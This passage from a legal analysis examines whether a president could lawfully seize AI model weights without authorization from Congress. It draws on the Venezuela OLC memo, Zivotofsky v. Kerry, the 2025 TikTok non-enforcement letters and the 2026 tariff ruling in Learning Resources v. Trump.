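The president's lawyers would begin with Rehnquist's view that Congress's silence does not imply disapproval. They would say that Congress has passed many laws to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, that those laws give the executive wide discretion, and that Congress could hardly have foreseen a crisis over a file that spies can copy. They would conclude that a gap in those laws invites the president to act.

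They would also cite Rehnquist's remark that presidential acts fall along a spectrum, particularly in international crises. The Congressional Research Service reads this as suggesting that Congress must forbid a foreign-policy action fairly specifically before a court will place it in Jackson's third category. If so, a statute that only sets up a different procedure for controlling weights might not be enough for a court to rule against the president. The steel case and *Little v. Barreme* suggest that it would be enough, and both are still good law.

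The lawyers need history for the rest of the argument. The executive branch has become skilled at supplying it, and did so most recently after the capture of Venezuela's president.

### How the executive defended the Venezuela operation

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face criminal charges. Congress had not authorized the operation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had already prepared a 22-page defense of it, dated December 23 according to Newsday. The department released a heavily redacted version ten days after the raid.

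JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026) says Assistant Attorney General Elliot Gaiser drafted the memorandum, which used a test from the office's own earlier opinions. Under that test, the president may use force without Congress if it serves an important national interest and if its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war in the constitutional sense." The office traces the test to a 1994 opinion on sending troops to Haiti, and later applied it to airstrikes in Libya and Syria. KEYT reports that the memorandum also cites at length a 1989 opinion by William Barr on arrests abroad.

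This is an example of gloss, in which past operations and the opinions that approved them serve as evidence of what Article II allows. Bloomberg Government predicted this kind of defense before the memorandum came out.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a hostile but detailed analysis, argues that the office relied on what each precedent permitted and left out its limit. The Haiti opinion approved ground troops partly because no bombing would come first, and the Libya opinion approved bombing partly because no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuela operation involved both bombing and ground troops. The analysis adds that neither Congress nor the courts ever ratified the test, though it concedes that they haven't challenged it aggressively.

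Lawyers defending a seizure of model weights could combine precedents in the same way. They could cite arms embargoes as precedent for acting with a foreign-policy purpose, and earlier factory seizures as precedent for taking physical control of private property. But under the embargo in *Curtiss-Wright*, the manufacturer kept its machine guns, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he cited a foreign-policy purpose for seizing steel mills.

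Executive opinions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Just Security notes that the Office of Legal Counsel usually writes down its approvals but not its refusals, so the published record favors presidential power. The Barr opinion was once secret, and Congress can't acquiesce in reasoning it hasn't seen, although it knew about the 1989 invasion of Panama that followed.

The Venezuela operation may become a precedent. Newsday reports that Senate Republicans voted to dismiss a resolution that would have limited further attacks, and a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee set out the legal case for the raid. Future lawyers will probably cite both, much as Rehnquist cited failed bills and a supportive Senate report. However, one party's policy committee doesn't represent Congress, and the Senate vote had nothing to do with AI companies.

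Courts also treat the use of force abroad and the seizure of property differently. They often refuse to decide whether a president may use force abroad, because they consider the question political or because nobody has the right to sue. As a result, the executive's war-powers precedents have accumulated with little review by judges. A developer whose servers the government had taken would plainly have a right to sue, and a judge would have to examine whether the practice the government claimed had actually existed.

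### Is there a practice of taking citizens' technology?

Whether past practice supports a seizure depends partly on how broadly the lawyers describe that practice. American history has many examples of "keeping strategic goods from foreign rivals," but the lawyers would need a much more specific record to show a practice of "taking a citizen's technology without a statute." Rehnquist described the practice fairly specifically, as the settlement of claims by executive agreement, and could point to dozens of examples. Courts that took the same approach would look for other takings and would not count export bans.

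The obvious precedents are weak. The 1941 factory seizures were too few to persuade Frankfurter, Lincoln took the telegraph lines during a civil war, and Wilson's attempt to stop the Miami cable ended with a licensing law. The seizure statutes that Frankfurter counted suggest that Congress habitually granted a limited power to seize property rather than tolerating an unlimited one.

Voluntary arrangements would not establish a practice of seizing model weights. If several developers, worried about spies, let the government guard copies of their weights and Congress raised no objection, that would show only that companies may consent to federal custody. Rehnquist faced a similar problem, because many claimants in past settlements had wanted the government to settle for them. He could answer that the United States had sometimes given up its citizens' claims without their consent, which nobody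 in the case disputed. To justify a seizure of weights by past practice, the president's lawyers would need a similar history of the government publicly taking technology over its owners' objections, repeated for long enough that Congress's silence suggested approval.

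## Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015) and the 2025 TikTok letters

A long silence from Congress can support a president's claim to power, but a developer fighting a seizure would argue that Congress had already chosen another way to protect technology. If a court agreed, the president would need an exclusive power, one that Congress can't restrict. The Supreme Court has only once upheld a president over a foreign-policy statute on that ground, in Zivotofsky v. Kerry, which concerned the birthplace line in a child's passport. In 2025, without going to court, the Justice Department claimed a much broader exclusive power in letters excusing companies from the law banning TikTok.

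### One line in a passport

President Truman recognized Israel in 1948, but no president up to the time of the case had taken an official position on which country owned Jerusalem. The State Department therefore wrote only "Jerusalem" in the passports of Americans born there. In 2002 Congress told the secretary of state to write "Israel" instead if they asked for it. President George W. Bush signed the law, but declared that a binding command would interfere with his power to decide the terms on which the United States recognizes foreign states. Palestinian leaders protested anyway, and crowds marched in Gaza.

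Later that year an American couple living in Jerusalem had a son, Menachem Zivotofsky. His mother asked the embassy in Tel Aviv for a passport showing "Jerusalem, Israel," the clerks refused, and the parents sued. The Supreme Court first ruled only that judges could decide the case. When the case returned to the Court as *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the family lost 6–3 on the passport.

### How the majority reached an exclusive power

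Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five justices. The State Department was openly disobeying a statute, so the case belonged in Jackson's third category, as the government admitted. The government could win only if the president alone had the power to recognize foreign states, and the Constitution never mentions recognition.

Kennedy started with the constitutional text, which says the president "shall receive Ambassadors." Eighteenth-century legal writers treated receiving a country's ambassador as recognizing its sovereignty. The president also negotiates treaties and nominates ambassadors, the other usual ways to recognize a state. The Senate has to approve some of these steps, but Congress can't begin any of them, so it can't recognize a state by itself. The historical evidence was less clear. Alexander Hamilton had argued during ratification that receiving ambassadors was "more a matter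 of dignity than of authority," and changed his mind only after President Washington received revolutionary France's envoy in 1793.

Kennedy then turned to what he called functional considerations, or which branch is better suited to recognizing foreign governments. Before foreign governments deal with the United States, they need to know whether it will receive their ambassadors, whether their officials are immune from lawsuits and whether they can sue in American courts. Kennedy thought the country had to speak "with one voice" on recognition, and that only the president can always do so. A president can also hold the secret talks that may precede recognition.

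No earlier case settled the question, but statements in several favored the president. Most past practice did too, though Kennedy conceded that history was "not all on one side." In 1818 Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, tried to push the president into recognizing what is now Argentina by proposing a salary for a minister there, but the House voted the proposal down. Andrew Jackson and Lincoln consulted Congress about recognizing new states, which Kennedy took as cooperation, not proof that Congress held the power. When President Carter recognized Beijing in place of Taiwan, Congress passed a law on how to deal with Taiwan, but nobody seriously argued that Congress could reverse his decision.

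The last step is the least convincing. Kennedy admitted that writing "Israel" in a passport would not itself recognize anything. But he thought that if Congress could make executive officials contradict the president's position in an official document, it would in effect be using the recognition power. The Court struck down the passport rule on that ground.

### The bigger power the government wanted

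The government had asked for much more. It claimed "exclusive authority to conduct diplomatic relations" and most other foreign-affairs powers, quoting the sole-organ passage from *Curtiss-Wright*. Kennedy wrote that the Court "declines to acknowledge that unbounded power."

Like Jackson in 1952, Kennedy treated the passage as unnecessary to a case about an embargo that Congress had authorized. He accepted that presidents have a unique role in communicating with foreign governments, but wrote that Congress makes the law whether a subject is foreign or domestic. He added that a foreign subject does not exempt the executive from Congress's "ordinary controls and checks," citing the steel case and *Little v. Barreme*.

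A developer could now quote a majority of the Court, where it once had only Jackson's footnote. The president's lawyers could answer that the Court left the wider power undecided, because Kennedy also wrote that the case did not require any rule broader than recognition. That is technically fair, but little in the surrounding pages helps them.

Scholars disagree about which half of the decision will last. Dorf on Law's *Zivotofsky May Be Remembered as Limiting Exclusive Presidential Power* (2015) predicted that the rejection of *Curtiss-Wright*'s broad language would overshadow the president's win. It compared the case to *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which let the military detain citizens but which lawyers now quote for its warning that war gives presidents no "blank check." Galbraith, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power*, thinks the opinion as a whole suggests that the *Curtiss-Wright*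 dicta still have influence.

Harrington (2017), in *Zivotofsky II and National Security Decisionmaking at the Lowest Ebb*, reads the decision as more favorable to presidential power. Kennedy relied partly on past practice and practical advantage to strike down a statute, and both tend to favor the executive. Harrington argues that even if judges confine the case to recognition, executive branch lawyers won't, and that many national security decisions never reach a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) also suggests that the reasoning could help the executive in later disputes.

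### "A first"

Chief Justice John Roberts opened his dissent by calling the decision "a first." In 225 years, he wrote, the Court had never let a president openly defy a statute on foreign affairs. He doubted that the recognition power was exclusive and thought it had nothing to do with a birthplace entry that a citizen could choose or decline.

Roberts thought the result made sense only if the president had the wider power over diplomacy that Kennedy claimed to reject. For that power, the government cited only *Curtiss-Wright*, which it invoked ten times in its brief.

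Roberts also wrote that Congress's acquiescence in a practice matters when a president acts without authorization, but not when a president claims a right to disregard a statute. On that view, the kind of history that helped the government in *Dames & Moore* would not help it once a court had placed a weights seizure in the third category. The majority evidently disagreed, since Kennedy spent several pages on history, but he had a continuous record of one specific kind of act going back to Washington.

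In a dissent that Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito joined, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that Kennedy's practical reasoning would "systematically favor the unitary President over the plural Congress." Lawyers defending a weights seizure would probably adopt this criticism as their own reading of the case.

### Could keeping technology from China be exclusive too?

Those lawyers could try to repeat Kennedy's steps with model weights in place of recognition.

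They would struggle to find support in the text of Article II. The recognition power could rest on the president's duty to receive ambassadors, but nothing in Article II mentions exports, inventions or private property. And although Congress can't recognize a state by itself, it has obvious ways to keep technology from China, such as banning a sale, requiring a license or paying for guards.

The practical argument is better, because stopping an intrusion takes secrecy and speed, which Kennedy counted in the president's favor. But he was concerned with giving foreign governments one clear answer, and deciding who holds model weights in California doesn't answer a question from any foreign government. The president can tell Beijing that the United States won't tolerate theft while Congress decides how developers must guard their models. An export law with many licenses and exceptions doesn't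 make the president contradict that message.

Congress could come closer to the passport rule by ordering the secretary of state to certify that China does not steal American models, after the president had told China that it does. The president could then challenge the statute under *Zivotofsky*. A court might well reject the argument because the certificate would have nothing to do with recognition, and even a win would protect only what the president says.

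The argument for an exclusive presidential power over strategic trade is weakest on past practice. Before the law at issue in Zivotofsky, Congress had never passed a law contradicting a president's formal position on recognition, but it has passed laws on strategic trade since the 1790s. An exclusive power would also prevent Congress from acting on the subject, so any limit in its export laws would fail whenever a president objected. That is a strange position for presidents to take, because they have long relied on those laws.

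The Foreign Commerce Clause makes the president's case harder still. Kennedy put it first in his list of Congress's powers over foreign relations. He wrote that a newly recognized country may find recognition hollow without easier trade, which requires action by Congress, and that Congress may express its disagreement with a recognition decision by imposing an embargo. The three dissenters agreed that Congress could impose one. Eight justices therefore thought that Congress keeps control of trade with a country even when the president has exclusive power to recognize its government. Selling weights to a Chinese company is foreign trade, so it falls within Congress's power.

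Theft is harder to classify because it isn't commerce. Justice Clarence Thomas's separate opinion gives the president the most help here. He read "the executive Power" to include every foreign-affairs power that the Constitution doesn't give to someone else. He relied on Locke, Blackstone, Washington's conduct in office, and the fact that Article I gives Congress only the legislative powers "herein granted," while Article II has no such limit. His examples of unlisted powers included repelling sudden attacks. A president might argue that expelling Chinese hackers is similar and requires seizing the servers.

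But Thomas wrote only for himself, and he split his vote. He agreed that Congress couldn't dictate the passport entry. He would have upheld the same rule for consular birth reports, because those concern citizenship and the Constitution gives Congress power over naturalization. In a footnote, he declined to say which prevails when the president's leftover power conflicts with one of Congress's listed powers. A seizure could create that conflict if an export law already covered the weights.

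### The letters to Apple and Google

In 2025 the Justice Department acted as though the president wins. The law at issue, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, passed by Congress in 2024, barred American companies from distributing TikTok or providing services to it unless the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation by January 19, 2025. The president could grant one 90-day extension, and only if there was "evidence of significant progress" toward a qualifying deal, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

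On January 20 President Trump ordered the department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the order several times. App stores and cloud companies still risked enormous penalties if they relied on the order, so the department sent them letters. The letters became public in July 2025 through a records request by Tony Tan, a software engineer who owned Google shares, as Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* recounts.

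Pamela Bondi, then the attorney general, set out the reasoning on April 5 in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). She wrote that Article II makes the president responsible for national security and foreign policy, and that the president had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" of TikTok would interfere with those duties. She had therefore concluded that the law "is properly read not to infringe upon such core Presidential" powers, and that the companies had committed no violation and could continue serving TikTok. She did not explain what the shutdown would interfere with, and her letters to Apple and Google cite no court decision.

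Bondi also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period. Her letters to Amazon and Microsoft of the same date did not include this promise. She based it on the attorney general's "plenary authority" over the government's lawsuits and on the power to settle them.

Trump was using foreign-affairs power to relax a law that Congress had passed to protect Americans from China, whereas a president who seized weights would be going further than Congress had. But if a president's view of foreign policy can override the deadline in the TikTok law, it can presumably also override an export-law procedure that hinders a seizure.

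### "Astonishing"

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argued that the letters in effect excuse the president from the constitutional duty to carry out the laws whenever foreign policy is at stake. Banning a foreign-controlled app regulates foreign commerce, which is Congress's power, and *Zivotofsky* covers only recognition. Rozenshtein also objected to the phrase "properly read." Lawyers may choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only when a statute is ambiguous, and the TikTok statute is clear and sets how much extra time the president may give.

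A post on the Substack newsletter Executive Functions went further, calling the letters perhaps the broadest claim of executive power its author had seen from any president. By the same logic, a president could ignore any of the many hundreds of statutes that touch on national security or foreign relations. The author also stressed that Bondi had not only declined to sue but had told companies they could keep doing what the statute forbade. That amounts to a "dispensing" power, meaning a power to license illegal conduct. American presidents don't have this power, which English kings once held, and the Supreme Court rejected the idea in *Kendall v. United States* in 1838.

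According to the post, the department may not have thought the theory through and might apply it only to TikTok, but that limit is doubtful because executive branch precedents tend to spread. A lawyer looking for authority to seize weights would likely use this one.

### What a defense would look like

Bondi's letters are too short to contain much of a defense, but she could have argued that the TikTok law assigns enforcement only to the attorney general and that presidents often leave laws unenforced. ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban*, summarizing reporting by the *New York Times*, mentions President Obama's decision to defer the deportation of immigrants brought to the country illegally as children. The comparison helps only partly, because Obama's administration said it could revoke the deferrals and never claimed that they made anyone's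 presence lawful. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told the *Times* that recent presidents had used their discretion aggressively but had not suspended a whole law or excused future violations of it.

In another letter to Google, the Justice Department also described a policy aim of protecting national security while keeping a platform that millions of Americans used. One could add that a sudden shutdown would have weakened the president's bargaining position in talks over a sale, much as creditors' claims threatened the Iranian money that Carter was using as a bargaining chip. That is a respectable reason for patience, but Carter had a statute that let him move the money, whereas the TikTok statute limited how long the president could wait.

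Harrington's reading of *Zivotofsky* offers the best legal theory, since it lets practical advantage count against a statute. But Harrington wrote eight years before the letters and applied the theory to covert action, electronic surveillance and captured enemy fighters. Those subjects are far removed from whether Americans may download a video app but much closer to theft by a foreign intelligence service, so a president responding to an intrusion would have a better claim to this theory than Trump had over TikTok. That president would still have to overcome the passages in which Kennedy limited the decision to recognition.

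### Leaving a company alone and taking its servers

Even if Bondi was right, her argument would only remove the statute as an obstacle to a seizure. A president who declines to sue Apple needs little else, because deciding whom to sue is ordinary executive work, but seizing a developer's servers also requires a power to take them. If a court read an export law as not binding the president, the seizure would move from Jackson's third category to the second, and the government would still have to show where its authority came from.

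The companies also face different risks. Apple kept its property and went on doing business with TikTok. Its risk is that a later administration will sue, which Rozenshtein thinks the letters probably wouldn't prevent. An AI developer would lose control of its most valuable asset as soon as officers seized its model weights.

A president could try to use such letters instead of sending officers. The government might ask a cloud company to lock a developer out of rented servers, and promise never to sue the company over any federal law it broke by helping. But in the TikTok letters the department gave up only claims belonging to the United States. The developer could still sue the cloud company for breaking their contract, and the attorney general has no authority to settle that claim.

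### Whether a court has ruled

No court appears to have ruled on the letters' theory. *TikTok v. Garland* predates the letters and concerned free speech. The letters are difficult to challenge because a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury caused by the government's action, and the companies that received the letters benefited from them.

In March 2026 Tan and another engineer, both shareholders in TikTok's competitors, filed a petition anyway in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. They challenge the deadline extensions, the order not to enforce the law and Trump's approval of a deal in January 2026. The deal moved TikTok's American business into a new company. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of it, just under the legal cap of 20, and the petitioners say ByteDance also kept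 the recommendation algorithm. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they asked to add allegations from a former employee, who says he lost his job because of the deal.

The government's response avoids the constitutional question. MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026) reports that the government asked the court to dismiss the petition, arguing that the investors filed too late and lack standing. In July the court left that request to the judges who will hear the merits, and the docket showed no decision by mid-November. Those judges could dismiss the case on either ground without ruling on Article II.

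## Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), the tariff case

The Trump administration claimed much less presidential power in defending its tariffs than it had in the TikTok letters. Its lawyers argued that Congress had authorized the tariffs and admitted that the president could not impose them in peacetime on his own authority. The Supreme Court then ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that Congress had not authorized the tariffs.

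In early 2025, President Trump declared two national emergencies, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and the other over trade deficits. To deal with them, he taxed imports under IEEPA, the law that President Carter had used to freeze Iran's assets. One set of tariffs taxed goods from every trading partner at 10 percent or more. Trump changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and twelve states sued, and on February 20, 2026, the Court ruled against the tariffs 6–3.

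The ruling interprets one statute, and a president who claimed inherent power to seize model weights would not be relying on a statute. But in seven opinions, the justices argued at length over whether a president should have more freedom when foreign affairs are involved.

### What the government conceded

Article I gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises," and a tariff is a tax on imports. In a passage that all six justices in the majority joined, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the framers gave no part of this power to the president. He noted that the government "concedes, as it must," that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. The government didn't rely on war powers either, and Roberts remarked that the United States "is not at war with every nation in the world."

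Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who would have upheld the tariffs, described the government's position using Jackson's categories. Trump claimed to be acting with Congress's permission, and asserted no power to impose these tariffs if Congress was silent or opposed. The administration's own lawyers had therefore already disclaimed the power to impose tariffs without a statute, which John Eastman argues presidents have.

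The concession gives a developer limited help, because the government gave up a power to tax and seizing model weights raises no money. Roberts stressed that the power to regulate commerce is "entirely distinct" from the power to tax. The president's lawyers could say they conceded nothing about commerce, let alone espionage. The developer would answer that the same section of Article I gives Congress both powers, so a president has no more inherent power over a sale of weights than over a tariff. That inference is fair, but the Court had no reason to draw it.

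### Regulating, taxing and taking

IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. The majority agreed that this doesn't include taxing it. Roberts pointed out that the statute uses nine verbs for what a president may do but never mentions tariffs or duties. The government couldn't name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but can't tax it. Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 combinations of IEEPA's verbs and objects, and found that, apart from "regulate" and "importation", none involved raising revenue.

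Kavanaugh gave two good reasons to read IEEPA as allowing tariffs. First, everyone agreed that the law lets a president block all imports from China, so the majority's reading lets a president stop the trade completely but not impose even a $1 tariff on it. Second, President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and a court upheld it under an older law two years before Congress reused that law's wording in IEEPA. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money, and that one decision by a specialized appeals court had not settled what the words meant.

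Like a tariff, a seizure differs in kind from a ban. If a power to forbid trade in something doesn't include a power to tax it, it may not include a power to take it from its owner. Kavanaugh's argument that a power to ban imports includes the milder power to tax them wouldn't support a seizure, because taking a company's weights is harsher than forbidding their export.

### The major questions doctrine

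Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress, not just a vague phrase, for an action of great economic or political importance. In 2023, for example, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt. Barrett illustrated the idea that year with a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The parent probably didn't agree to two days of roller coasters and a night in a hotel.

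Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about why the major questions doctrine exists. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's lawmaking power, so Congress must grant a power clearly even if an ordinary reader would already find it in the text. Barrett thinks judges should not reject the most natural reading of a statute. In her view, a reasonable person reads a law with the Constitution in mind and expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. She would accept less obvious evidence that Congress granted a power than Gorsuch would.

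The Supreme Court's official report gives this lineup:

| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | Major questions doctrine | Separate opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Requires clear permission, which IEEPA doesn't give | Gorsuch and Barrett each also wrote alone |
| Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer | Kagan wrote for all three, and Jackson also wrote alone |
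| Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito | Yes | IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs anyway | Kavanaugh wrote for all three, and Thomas also wrote alone |

### Is foreign affairs an exception?

Kavanaugh argued that Congress often writes foreign-affairs laws in broad terms because it wants the president to have flexibility, so a judge who demands precise wording is likely to misread them. The Court had never used the major questions doctrine against a president in this field. In *Hamdi*, for instance, it found that a law authorizing "all necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks allowed the military to detain an American citizen, although the law didn't mention detention.

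Kavanaugh also quoted the 1952 footnote in which Robert Jackson narrowed *Curtiss-Wright*. Jackson wrote that the strict limits on how much power Congress may delegate to the president in domestic matters don't apply to external affairs. The footnote therefore mainly helps a president who is acting under a broad statute.

Quoting an opinion that Kavanaugh had written the year before, Roberts accepted that presidents have some independent powers over foreign affairs "even without congressional authorization." He also accepted that Congress may mean to give presidents wide flexibility on many national-security matters. But he refused to make an exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the tariff power to "Congress alone" even though tariffs obviously affect other countries. He left open whether other foreign-affairs powers should be treated differently, writing "whatever may be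 said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs." He also rejected an exception for emergencies, citing Jackson's warning about such powers.

Gorsuch would decide whether the major questions doctrine applies by asking where a power comes from, not whether the president has a foreign-policy purpose for using it. If a president is using only powers that Article II grants, the doctrine doesn't apply. If both branches have some authority, as they do over the armed forces, it may apply with less force. If the power belongs to Congress under Article I, the president needs clear permission from Congress to use it. Gorsuch explained *Dames & Moore* as a case of overlapping powers, because the Court had thought presidents had some power of their own to settle claims.

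Kavanaugh called this approach "jurisprudentially chaotic," since lawyers have never agreed on what "inherent" and "independent" mean. Gorsuch answered that an exception for foreign affairs would be no easier to apply. The Court had applied the doctrine to federal rules on climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, both of which crossed borders. Gorsuch's argument seems stronger, because a president can find a foreign-policy purpose for almost anything, as Truman did for steel. No other justice joined his opinion, although Roberts's reasoning about tariffs comes close to it.

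Thomas, also writing alone, argued that Congress can give the president nearly complete control over foreign commerce, because the English king once held that power and nobody has a right to trade abroad. In 1790, for example, Congress let President Washington write the rules for trading with Native American tribes, and set a $1,000 penalty for breaking them. But Thomas's theory doesn't justify a president taking control of foreign commerce before Congress has given it.

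### A seizure with no statute behind it

The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, so it would not apply if a president seized weights on inherent power alone. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine does not apply when a president exercises "only his own inherent Article II powers." The tariff case did not reject seizures based on inherent power, so a developer challenging one would do better to rely on *Youngstown*.

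The case still matters because a judge can ask whether a power comes from Article I or Article II even when no statute is involved. The president's lawyers would also almost certainly argue, as a fallback, that some statute allowed the seizure, and then the justices' disagreement about the doctrine would be directly relevant.

### Which article covers model weights?

Gorsuch's opinion suggests that power over a sale of weights to a Chinese company belongs to Congress under Article I. He listed foreign commerce among Congress's powers and quoted H. Jefferson Powell's view that the president has no independent power directly to regulate or tax it. Powell holds this view even though he is a moderate defender of presidential power who thinks John Marshall believed in some independent presidential authority over foreign policy.

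In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) applied Gorsuch's test to several other powers and likewise concluded that a president has no inherent authority to stop a private company from selling ordinary goods abroad. If the export-control statute didn't cover a ban on civilian technology, the president could not rely on inherent authority to impose one.

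Del Terzo thinks the president has a better claim over technology with clear military uses, such as advanced sensors or parts for directed-energy weapons. The president commands the armed forces and has some responsibility of his own for national defense, so a ban on exporting such technology might draw on both articles. Del Terzo treats civilian AI applications as commercial.

Model weights are hard to place on either side, because the same file can draft a customer's emails and help an army find flaws in an enemy's software. The president's lawyers would stress the military uses, and the developer would stress the commercial ones. A court might well accept that the most capable models have enough military value to make Article II relevant.

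The military value of model weights would help a president defend an export ban more than a seizure. Steel had military value too when Truman seized the mills, and the Court still ruled that he couldn't take them. Military value may explain why a president has some say over where a product goes, but it doesn't follow that he can take it.

If hackers are stealing the weights, the president's power to drive them out has the strongest connection to Article II. Gorsuch allowed that presidents "may even enjoy" some leftover foreign-affairs powers under the words "executive Power," though he cited scholars on both sides. Taking the servers from their owner is harder to tie to Article II. In arguing against Thomas, Gorsuch quoted James Madison on the "legislative power over captures" and Alexander Hamilton, who also classed rules about captures as legislative. This suggests that the captures clause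 belongs on Congress's side of Gorsuch's line, but only weakly, because neither Madison nor Hamilton was discussing the seizure of an American company's property at home.

Any payment to the developer is easier to classify. Del Terzo considers spending the clearest example of a power belonging only to Congress, since no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation. If a seizure requires the government to compensate the developer, as Justice Douglas thought, the president would need Congress to appropriate the money even if Article II authorized the seizure itself.

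Gorsuch said only that the demand for clear permission from Congress may be weaker where powers overlap, so overlap alone isn't enough for the president to win under his test. If there were no permission at all, a judge would still have to apply Jackson's categories and ask what Congress had done.

### Falling back on a statute

IEEPA would be an obvious basis for a fallback argument. Besides "regulate," it lets a president "block," "direct and compel," and "prevent or prohibit" transfers and exports. Those words suit an order to keep weights in the country much better than they suited a tax. Roberts described them as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," and a developer about to send its weights to Shanghai would be one of those domestic actors.

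But a foreign country or one of its nationals must have an interest in the property. A Chinese buyer with a signed contract might have one, though a spy probably doesn't acquire one by trying to steal the model weights.

IEEPA also gives much weaker support for taking possession than for stopping a transfer. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that in 1941 Congress amended the wartime Trading with the Enemy Act to let the president take title to foreign-owned property and use it. Congress left that language out when it wrote IEEPA in 1977. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added a narrower power to confiscate property, but only the property of foreign people, organizations or countries involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. That power wouldn't cover an American developer's weights. The president's lawyers could correctly reply that the emergency order described earlier gives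 the government only temporary control, but IEEPA would still require a foreign interest in the weights.

The size of the order would partly determine whether such a claim raises a major question. Roberts compared the trillions of dollars at stake in the tariffs with the stakes in earlier cases, including one over an eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion. Custody of one model for ten days might cost less than that, but custody of every frontier model could cost far more. Roberts also counted against the tariffs the fact that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in almost half a century, so lawyers defending a seizure would want to find an earlier president who had used the statute to take an American company's technology.

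It isn't clear that a majority would apply the major questions doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not, the three dissenters and the three who reached their result without it. He concluded that the question was still open. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, also thinks Roberts's wording leaves room for a majority to adopt an exception for subjects other than tariffs. A president relying on a broad statute about sensitive technology would therefore have a better chance than Trump had.

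### What if the president calls it war?

Everyone in the tariff case assumed that the country was at peace. Dreeben, who spent more than thirty years at the Justice Department, points out that war would raise a different issue, because the president then has inherent, though far from exclusive, authority as commander in chief. He worries that "wartime" is a flexible idea that a president willing to announce new conflicts could turn into an enormous loophole.

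A president could try to claim wartime power over model weights by calling a Chinese intrusion an act of war. Kavanaugh's dissent cites precedents for wartime power over trade. President Polk charged tariffs at Mexican ports occupied by American forces, Lincoln charged a fee for permission to trade with the Confederacy, and McKinley taxed imports into occupied parts of the Philippines. The Supreme Court upheld or approved each of these powers.

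All three examples concern trade with an enemy or with territory under military occupation. They rested on the idea that a president who could stop such trade entirely could also allow it on conditions. A California developer isn't trading with an enemy when a spy breaks into its network, and California isn't under military occupation. Truman was fighting an actual war when he seized the steel mills, and Justice Black still refused to extend the theater of war to them. Calling the intrusion a war would strengthen the case for striking back at the hackers more than the case for taking the developer's property.

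### Where the justices' reasoning leads

None of the seven opinions discusses a seizure of technology, and a justice's reasoning about tariffs is a poor guide to how that justice would vote in a real emergency. That reasoning does show which arguments each group of justices would find easier to accept.

Roberts's opinion, which Gorsuch and Barrett joined, favors an AI developer if the president relies on loose statutory wording to do something very large and new. Roberts worried that once a president has such a power, Congress can take it back only with enough votes to override a veto. That concern applies equally to an inherent power that a court infers from Congress's silence. Kavanaugh thought Congress had other means, especially its control of spending, which the Senate had tried to use against Truman's seizure in 1952. But Congress might cut off money too late if the president needed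 the weights for only a week.

Under her own approach, Barrett would read a vague phrase in the context of surrounding laws, including the many statutes in which Congress allowed seizures but limited when they could happen or how long they could last. Those statutes might persuade her that a reasonable reader would not find an unlimited power to seize in the phrase.

Kagan's group would reach a similar result through ordinary statutory interpretation. She objected that if IEEPA allowed tariffs of any size, presidents could ignore the limits in the tariff laws. An AI developer could make the same objection if the president claimed that a general emergency power let him bypass the procedures in an export law. Kagan did not discuss inherent power over foreign affairs, because the government had claimed none.

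Kavanaugh and Alito would read a broadly worded foreign-affairs statute in a president's favor, which helps the fallback argument considerably. But Kavanaugh also wrote that Congress can write such statutes narrowly and that the Court has enforced the limits when Congress has done so. His dissent is therefore much less useful to a president under the export laws, which require a license or a hearing and don't mention taking property.

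Thomas's opinion could support arguments for or against presidential power over model weights. On his theory, nobody has a right to trade abroad, so Congress could give the president complete control over exports of weights. But he treated property differently, writing that the government may not deprive people of life, liberty or property under a rule "not enacted by the legislature." He traced the principle to a 1611 case in which an English court held that the king could not ban new buildings in London without Parliament.

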